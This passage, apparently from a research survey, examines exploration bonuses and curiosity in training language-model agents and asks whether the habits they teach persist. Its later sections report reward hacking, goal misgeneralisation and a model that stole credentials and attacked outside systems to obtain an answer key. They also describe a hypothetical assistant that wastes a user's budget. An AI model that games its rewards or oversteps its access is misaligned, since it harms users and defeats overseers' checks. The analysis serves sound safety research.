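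The bonus may also have had little room to increase variety. The original model already used about 40 different search sequences in 64 attempts at a question, and training on the task reward raised this to about 45. In mathematics, such training often causes variety to collapse.

Under the standard GRPO formula, a fixed weight does not keep a bonus for novel searches subordinate on questions the agent cannot answer. With a weight of 0.1, a wrong answer with a novel search earns a tenth as much as a right answer, but the bonus stays comparatively small only when the group contains a right answer. If all eight attempts are wrong and only one has a novel search, that attempt's advantage is 2.65, the same as that of a single right answer among eight attempts with no bonuses.

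### Alternating task and exploration episodes

*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives task and exploration rewards in separate episodes instead of adding them together. It trains one model on both kinds of episode, rather than training a separate explorer, with five task episodes for every exploration episode. In a task episode, the agent earns a reward only for success. In an exploration episode, it has no task, and its reward is the share of listed places, objects and possible actions that it discovers.

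GRPO compares exploration episodes only with each other, so discovering objects can never outscore completing a task. The reward for discovery is also finite, because the list of objects comes from the simulator's internal state and each object counts once. An agent would therefore gain nothing by watching a random screen for longer.

The study first measured how well agents explore without such training. Two small open models covered 28.5% and 22.2% of the items, and training them only on tasks reduced their coverage to 18.8% and 12.6%. One task-trained agent, asked to explore a bedroom, stopped after a single step. An agent trained on both kinds of episode covered 87% of the same room in 49 steps. Among other things, it learned that it could carry only one object at a time.

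Exploration training also improved performance on the tasks themselves. These are the average success rates for a 4-billion-parameter model in three text-based environments, where the agent did household chores, science experiments and crafting:

| Training | Task attempted directly | Task after an exploration phase |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
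| Five task episodes to one exploration episode | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploring before a task helped only the agents that had learned to explore. The other agents' notes often contained too little information to be useful. In failed household tasks, exploration training cut the share of repeated actions from 63.4% to 24.9%, which probably explains why the training helped even without an exploration phase.

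The ratio replaces the bonus weight and also needs tuning. In the household environment, direct success was 84.6% with task episodes only, 90.5% at five to one and 87.9% at ten to one. At one to five it fell to 79.5%, below training on tasks alone. Ye and colleagues used the same environment in their main results, which may make the chosen ratio look better than it is. In the science environment, direct success rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

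The method needs a simulator that can list everything worth discovering, which real software rarely provides. A reward for trying every available action would also be dangerous in a real email account, where the actions include deleting and sending messages. The researchers recommend permission controls, monitoring and human oversight before anyone deploys such agents.

### Penalising steps that reveal nothing new

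Another approach penalizes repetition instead of rewarding novelty. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Goh and colleagues, 2026) subtracts 1/40 of the success reward whenever a step returns an observation that the agent has already received in the same episode. Detecting a repeat only requires checking whether the text of the two observations is identical.

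In the household environment, every failed action returns the same message, so the agent receives a penalty for each failure after the first, whichever action it tried. Over an episode of fixed length, the penalty is smallest when the agent sees as many different observations as possible, so it works much like a reward for coverage within the episode.

Unlike a novelty bonus, a penalty for familiar observations cannot increase the agent's total reward. In the screen example, watching an endless series of new pictures would earn zero, so the task would remain the better plan. Even if all ten steps of the task returned familiar observations, the penalties would total 0.163, leaving the task worth 0.186. However, an agent that has never completed the task could still keep watching the screen, because new pictures let it avoid the penalty.

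The penalties can also add up to more than the success reward. An episode in the household environment lasts up to 50 steps, so an agent that only repeats itself loses about 1.2 times that reward. If an agent could end an episode early, it might learn to give up. An agent that expected ten more repeated steps would benefit from continuing only if its chance of success were above 25%.

Dupty and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter agents with identical settings except for the penalty. After 100 training steps, they tested both on household tasks in rooms that had not appeared in training:

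| Behaviour | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeated an observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Episodes in which the agent found the target object | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Failed actions followed by a valid one | 50.8% | 64.2% |

The agent with the penalty also completed more tasks. After 300 steps, it succeeded on 94.0% of household tasks and 78.3% of tasks in a simulated online shop. The best earlier method in the comparison had published success rates of 90.6% and 67.1%, but that method used a different learning algorithm, so the test with identical settings is better evidence for the effect of the penalty.

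Exact matching suits environments that describe the same situation in the same words. A web page with a running clock would look new at every visit, and the agent could reload it without penalty. The penalty can also discourage useful repetition, such as returning to a list of results to compare products. This may be why it barely changed behaviour in the shop, where 40.8% of steps were repetitive, compared with 43.3% for an agent trained with another method.

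### Whether frontier developers use such bonuses

None of these studies shows whether the companies with the most capable models use exploration bonuses. There is some interest from industry, since researchers at Tencent, Xiaomi and Meituan worked on CDE, ICPO and *Look Before You Leap* respectively. But the experiments trained open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the papers do not describe how any company trains its products.

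A model's behaviour does not show whether its training rewarded exploration either. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5% of the items on average and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 covered 49.3%, both far more than the small open models. Claude may explore well because its training rewarded exploration, or because a stronger model better understands what an instruction to explore requires. Only the developers' descriptions of their training rewards could show which explanation is right, and the research on bonuses does not include them.

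## Whether the methods carry over to capable general agents

Most of the agents described so far began training with no knowledge of their world, and the bonus gave them a reason to explore it. A capable general agent may not need the bonus. If it has already learned that information helps with its tasks, it can gather information for that purpose. The designer could then remove the bonus, although the agent may keep the behaviour that the bonus taught it.

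### Curiosity as a means to an end

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argues that such an AI needs a curiosity drive early in training but can probably do without one later. He last revised the argument in January 2026. The AI he has in mind has one part that learns from scratch and another that supplies its rewards, as he thinks the brain does. At first the learning part has learned nothing about the world or itself, so it can't work out that exploring is useful and has to be rewarded for it. Later, an AI trying to invent a better solar cell will look for new information because it has learned that this tends to help. People do the same when they read a very boring book for the sake of something they want.

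Byrnes also thinks a lasting curiosity drive would be dangerous. An AI with one might hesitate to rescue someone from a fire because it was curious about how burning people behave. An AI that only wanted to save the person would still consider every option, since doing so makes a rescue more likely.

One critic replied that situations keep changing, and that an AI without the drive might overlook a fire hose or a hot floor and fail to correct its plan. Byrnes answered that a chess program doesn't need a special reward for keeping its queen, because it can learn from experience that losing the queen is usually bad. The analogy is imperfect because a chess program that loses its queen can learn from the result of the game, but an agent that never opens a file doesn't learn what was in it. Experience may therefore not correct a habit of looking too little.

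Another participant suggested starting with a trained language model, which might already have goals and so not need a reward for curiosity. This would avoid the problem of an agent that starts out knowing nothing. However, Byrnes thinks language models differ too much from brain-like AI for their good behaviour to be evidence of how brain-like AI would behave. His argument therefore needs separate testing for assistants built on language models.

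Gwern Branwen, in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, doubts that AI systems need a curiosity drive even at the start. He argues that curiosity helps only some agents in some environments. The environment must contain things worth learning and be predictable enough for learning to help. The agent must be able to turn knowledge into reward, remember what it finds, and live long enough for the learning to be worthwhile. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's skills into its brain, but developers can copy a trained network into every new robot, and a fleet of robots can pool its experience.

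Branwen suggests that such a fleet could explore by committing each agent to a different hypothesis until the agent succeeds or is destroyed. No individual agent would then be curious. This might be efficient for the fleet, but it would not help a user whose project was used for a failed experiment.

### Evidence that agents learn to investigate

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether exploration can emerge from the task reward alone. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to choose among three slot machines or to find a goal on a small grid. Each problem stayed the same for a random number of episodes, and the model could see a limited record of its recent actions and rewards. In the table, 0 is the score of random play and 1 that of an agent that already knows the best policy:

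| Average episodes per problem | Memory, in tokens | Slot machines | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,024 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| 30 | 64 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

The agent did well when it could remember enough of what it learned and use it in later episodes, as Branwen's account predicts. With 30 episodes per problem, it beat Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, which scored 0.61 on the slot machines. But the training data came from random actions, and the researchers gave the agent a record of random play before each test. The agent therefore did not do the early exploration itself, which is consistent with Byrnes's claim that a beginner needs help.

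The agent may have done some of this exploration for reasons other than earning later reward. On the slot machines, it explored about as well when training counted only the reward from the current episode, which removed its incentive to gather information for later episodes. Rentschler and Roberts suspect that variation in the model's value estimates made it try different machines. On the grid, the same change lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41, so planning for later episodes seems to have mattered more there.

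An intrinsic reward can also be trained to stop encouraging exploration once it is no longer needed. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) trained the reward to improve task performance over 200 episodes in which a hidden goal stayed in one place. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new locations until it found the goal, then to return there without exploring further.

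An agent that already plans for its own uncertainty may do worse with an intrinsic bonus. *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization* (2020) describes such an agent that did not need a bonus. When the researchers added one for changes in the agent's beliefs, the bonus for crashing into a door outweighed the penalty for crashing, because a crash revealed a lot about the door. Two other algorithms could not learn several of the tasks without a bonus. With a bonus, they learned to use their sensors but then stopped improving.

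Language-model agents often fail to use information that is right in front of them. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions in the environments where agents were working, either as a file or as a documented command. They then recorded how often the agents came across the solution and how often they opened or used it:

| Tasks | Came across the solution | Opened or used it |
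|---|---|---|
| Command-line work | 79–81% of runs | 37–50% |
| Fixing software issues | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Everyday tasks in simulated apps | Over 90% | At most 6% |

An analysis of the agents' reasoning indicated that when they left a solution alone, they generally hadn't mentioned it. This suggests that they weren't ignoring it because they suspected a trap or wanted to avoid cheating. They were able to use the solution, since they did much better when the researchers put it directly in the prompt. With one model, more reasoning effort raised use of the solution on command-line tasks from 11% to 37%. Instructions to explore first also improved results on the original tasks, though only by about 2.6% on average.

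These results weaken the assumption that an agent able to use information will also look for it. They don't refute Byrnes, who was writing about a different and more capable kind of AI. The tests used gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and versions of Command A Reasoning, and newer models may do better. A developer who plans to remove a bonus should still check that the agent investigates when it needs to.

### What remains when the weight is zero

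An agent can keep its old behavior after λ reaches zero (see the section on decay schedules). *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that changing λ affects only future rewards, while past bonuses persist in the value estimates.

In the screen example, suppose the agent has learned with λ = 0.1 that watching the screen is worth 1, and it correctly values the task at 0.349. The designer then sets λ to zero. If the agent uses Q-learning with a step size of 0.1, each further look changes its estimate W to

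W + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9W − W) = 0.99W

The agent looks another 105 times before W drops below 0.349, and then turns to the task. With a step size of 0.01, it looks about 1,050 times. If the designer freezes the agent's weights when λ becomes zero, W never changes and the agent watches the screen forever. The same happens if training continues but never includes the screen. An assistant with fixed weights may therefore keep habits from the bonus unless it had enough suitable training after the bonus was removed.

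No published experiment seems to have removed an exploration bonus and then measured how often the agent still made useless detours for information. The closest is in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). The researchers trained an agent on curiosity alone on one map of a 3D game, then trained it with the task reward on another map with unfamiliar textures. It learned faster and earned more reward than an agent that had pursued both rewards from scratch on the second map. Some of what it learned from curiosity therefore remained useful after the change, although the agent had also had extra training. The comparison measured reward, so it doesn't show whether unhelpful habits persisted too.

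Mark and colleagues trained new policies offline on an explorer's recorded data, either with or without the explorer's RND bonus, and the policies trained without the bonus did better. In one maze task, the bonus had grown during exploration instead of fading. But the new policies started from scratch, so the experiments tested only the removal of the bonus, not whether an existing policy would lose the habits it had learned from it.

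*Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021) keeps the exploration habit in a separate component. It first trains an exploration policy on an intrinsic reward, then adds that policy's preferences f_explore to those of the task policy:

preference for an action = f_task + α × f_explore

A footnote suggests lowering α over time if exploration conflicts with the task, much as PIES phases out advice. An ordinary language model has no separate setting like α to lower, because the same weights produce its exploratory behavior and its other skills.

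A direct test would start by training two identical agents, one with a bonus and one without, until both did the task equally well. The researchers would then remove the bonus and train both on the task reward alone. At intervals, they would offer each agent a new source of useless information and count the steps it spent there. Any difference between the agents would measure the bonus's remaining effect, and the repeated tests would show how quickly that effect faded.

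### How long other habits last

Experiments on other learned behaviour give indirect evidence, and the results vary widely. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) first trained small learners on conduct learned from humans, then trained them in an environment that rewarded only task completion. One network that kept replaying its earlier experience broke the conduct rule at most 0.01% of the time, both before and after the change. In another setting, the earlier behaviour had begun to reverse after 50 rounds of training, before the learner had met most situations. When 2,000 rounds of task-only training came first, some learners still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds of learning from humans.

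The kind of later training may also matter. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) cites findings that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs erases less of its earlier abilities than supervised training on fixed answers. If it also erases less of a model's habits, a final phase of reinforcement learning on the task reward might leave much of a tendency to explore intact.

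Good task performance would not rule this out. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) found that networks with different training histories reached similar accuracy after the same later training, but their internal representations still differed. The paper found only modest practical effects from these differences, but two agents with the same score may still respond differently to something new.

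In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that was only correlated with the reward in training. A drive to seek information that persists after training would be an example, because exploration accompanied success in training but may not do so in deployment. OpenAI describes a related problem called reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it believes its grader will reward instead of what the designers intended.

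Reward hacking provides some evidence about when such habits appear. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the training prompt described a loophole, and two models exploited it in nearly every attempt. When the researchers removed the description for testing, the hacking almost disappeared, so the habit was evidently tied to the prompt. A developer might try the same with curiosity by telling a model during training that exploration earns a reward, then omitting that statement later. Ye and colleagues took a similar approach by giving exploration its own episodes, but they did not test whether this prevents unwanted exploration in ordinary tasks.

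Other habits spread further. Researchers at Anthropic trained a large model on 80 environments that they knew it could cheat in. In simulated security tests, the model then stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key, which an earlier version never did. But it appeared well behaved in tests without a clear grader. An agent trained with a bonus for gathering information might likewise seek information for its own sake only in situations like those that earned the bonus. For a coding assistant, the trigger could be an unfamiliar file, which it would meet in almost every job.

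### Which assumptions still hold

The methods rely on conditions that are easier to meet in a game than in an assistant's work. Some of these conditions hold for an assistant whose weights stay fixed after release but fail for one that keeps learning from its users.

| Assumption | Fixed weights | Learning in use |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit bonus | In training, or if the surrounding software adds one | If the developer adds one |
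| A trustworthy task reward | Not reliably, and errors stay in the weights | Not reliably, and errors keep shaping behaviour |
| An end to training | Yes | No |
| Episodes that can be reset | In training; in use, only the conversation | In practice environments; in use, not what the assistant has learned |
| A known cost function | For money, time and computation | For the same costs |
| A model for the shield | For simple rules about single actions | For the same rules |

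Fixed bonus weights, decay schedules, EIPO's multiplier and bonus reshaping all adjust a bonus that the designer can read as a number. An assistant whose model weights are fixed normally receives no reward in use, so these methods can't change it after release. One exception is WorldLLM, described in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which keeps written hypotheses about its environment and revises them as it makes observations. It chooses actions using a reward for prediction error, without changing the language model's weights. A designer could switch off a bonus like this during use.

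When an agent learned a habit from the task reward or from human text, there is no bonus to adjust. Amayuelas and colleagues regard weighing curiosity against the task as an open problem for agents that act through language and tools. They also object to calling CDE's bonus "curiosity", because it measures how unusual the model's own text is rather than what the model has learned about its environment.

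The most serious difficulty is the assumption that the task reward can be trusted. In the screen example, suppose the agent finds a loophole that gives the prize of 1 after two steps instead of ten. The loophole then has a discounted value of 0.81, compared with 0.349 for the real task. Once EIPO's task policy has found the loophole, an agent doing the real task scores 0.461 less than that policy, so the multiplier rises and pushes the agent towards the loophole. A guarantee that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged would also preserve the loophole, because using it is the best policy under the task reward.

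Reinforcement learning can make such cheating more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks and linked reinforcement learning to substantially more hacking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that leading models often scored well on the visible reward but badly on hidden safety objectives, even without training on those tasks. Anthropic reports that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that its pre-release audits missed a severe case of misalignment.

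Decay schedules need training to end, so they suit a model with fixed weights better than an assistant that keeps learning. The bounded potentials of Lidayan and colleagues don't need training to end in principle, but an assistant that meets new projects every day might take a very long time to run out of discoveries.

Developers can restore a practice repository after each training episode. In real use, a new conversation clears the assistant's context but doesn't recover a deleted file or refund the user's money. Clearing the context can still help by removing habits learned in it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three of five models learned to cheat over a series of games with a persistent record. They often needed several games to discover the hack, but a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. Its weights had not changed, so the record must have carried the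 habit from game to game. An assistant that also updates its weights could keep such a habit after the record was gone.

A user's budget is close to ideal for a cost limit because software can count every cent. The software can also stop the assistant when the money runs out, whether or not the assistant's weights change. But a hard stop doesn't make the assistant spend the money sensibly. Other things a limit might cover, such as unnecessary looks at private files, are harder to count.

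A full shield needs a list of every possible outcome of each action, which nobody can supply for an arbitrary command on an unfamiliar computer. Rules for single actions, such as a ban on changes outside one folder, are easier to carry over. ProbGuard relies on past behaviour, so it may become less accurate as an assistant keeps learning.

Training a separate explorer works well for a model whose weights stay fixed after release, since the developer can release only the task policy. With a language model, the developer could return to a version from before the bonus was added and train it on the task reward. Supervised training on the explorer's transcripts would be riskier, because it might teach the released model to take the same detours. An assistant that keeps learning after release, however, has to do at least some of its exploring on real tasks, where users bear the consequences.

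### An assistant that overspends on a bug

Suppose a user gives an assistant $10 to fix a bug in how a program displays dates. The assistant spends $8 reading the payment code and runs out of money before it finishes the repair. It may have learned to seek information for its own sake, it may have had good reason to investigate, or its training may have rewarded the wrong thing. Engländer and colleagues measured the opposite failure, ignoring useful information.

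The payment code may be more relevant than it looks. Suppose a working repair is worth $40, and there is a 5% chance that the fault lies in the payment code. If it does, reading three files raises the chance of a repair from zero to 80%. The expected gain is 0.05 × 0.8 × $40, or $1.60. At 50 cents a file, reading three files costs $1.50, which is just worthwhile even if the assistant finds nothing. Reading all sixteen would cost $8 and would not be worthwhile. The user therefore has to judge the investigation by what the assistant could have expected at the time.

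If training rewarded successful repairs but didn't penalize the cost of reading files, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the fault would justify opening every file. The assistant would overspend even if it didn't value information for its own sake.

An assistant that had learned a taste for information would keep reading the payment code even if it knew the code could not affect the bug. The user could test for this by showing it that the code belongs to a separate program, at which point an assistant reading only to fix the bug should stop. To distinguish such a taste from a reward that ignores reading time, the user could offer two irrelevant files of the same length, one of which the assistant has just read. An assistant with a taste for information would prefer the unfamiliar file, whereas one whose reward merely ignored reading time would have no reason to prefer either.

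Retraining would provide stronger evidence. The developer could start with four identical copies and vary both the bonus and the charge for reading. After removing the bonus, the developer would count how often each copy read code that it knew was irrelevant:

| Training | If the bonus left a taste | If the reward ignored cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus, no charge for reading | Detours | Detours |
| Bonus, with a charge | Detours, perhaps fewer | None |
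| No bonus, no charge | None | Detours |
| No bonus, with a charge | None | None |

The last column assumes that the faulty reward also increases with something the detours produce, such as a longer report. If the reward merely fails to penalize detours, they should appear only where the assistant sees some chance of finding the fault. Both causes could also be present, and then both copies in the middle rows would make detours.

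Amayuelas and colleagues propose a similar test for curiosity. Given several actions of similar value to the task, a curious agent should prefer the most informative one, and this preference should disappear when researchers remove the intrinsic signal. If an agent still preferred informative actions after the intrinsic bonus had ended, the second part of the test would miss it because there would be no signal left to remove. The first part would detect the preference, but a preference between equally useful actions doesn't harm the user.

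A more useful measure is how much the assistant will pay to open an unfamiliar file. The developer could offer unfamiliar files that the assistant knows are irrelevant and raise the price until it stops opening them. If it stops at 30 cents, its taste for each file is worth 0.75% of the $40 repair. In a project with sixteen such files, that could still waste up to $4.80. Repeating the measurement during later training would show whether the taste was fading.
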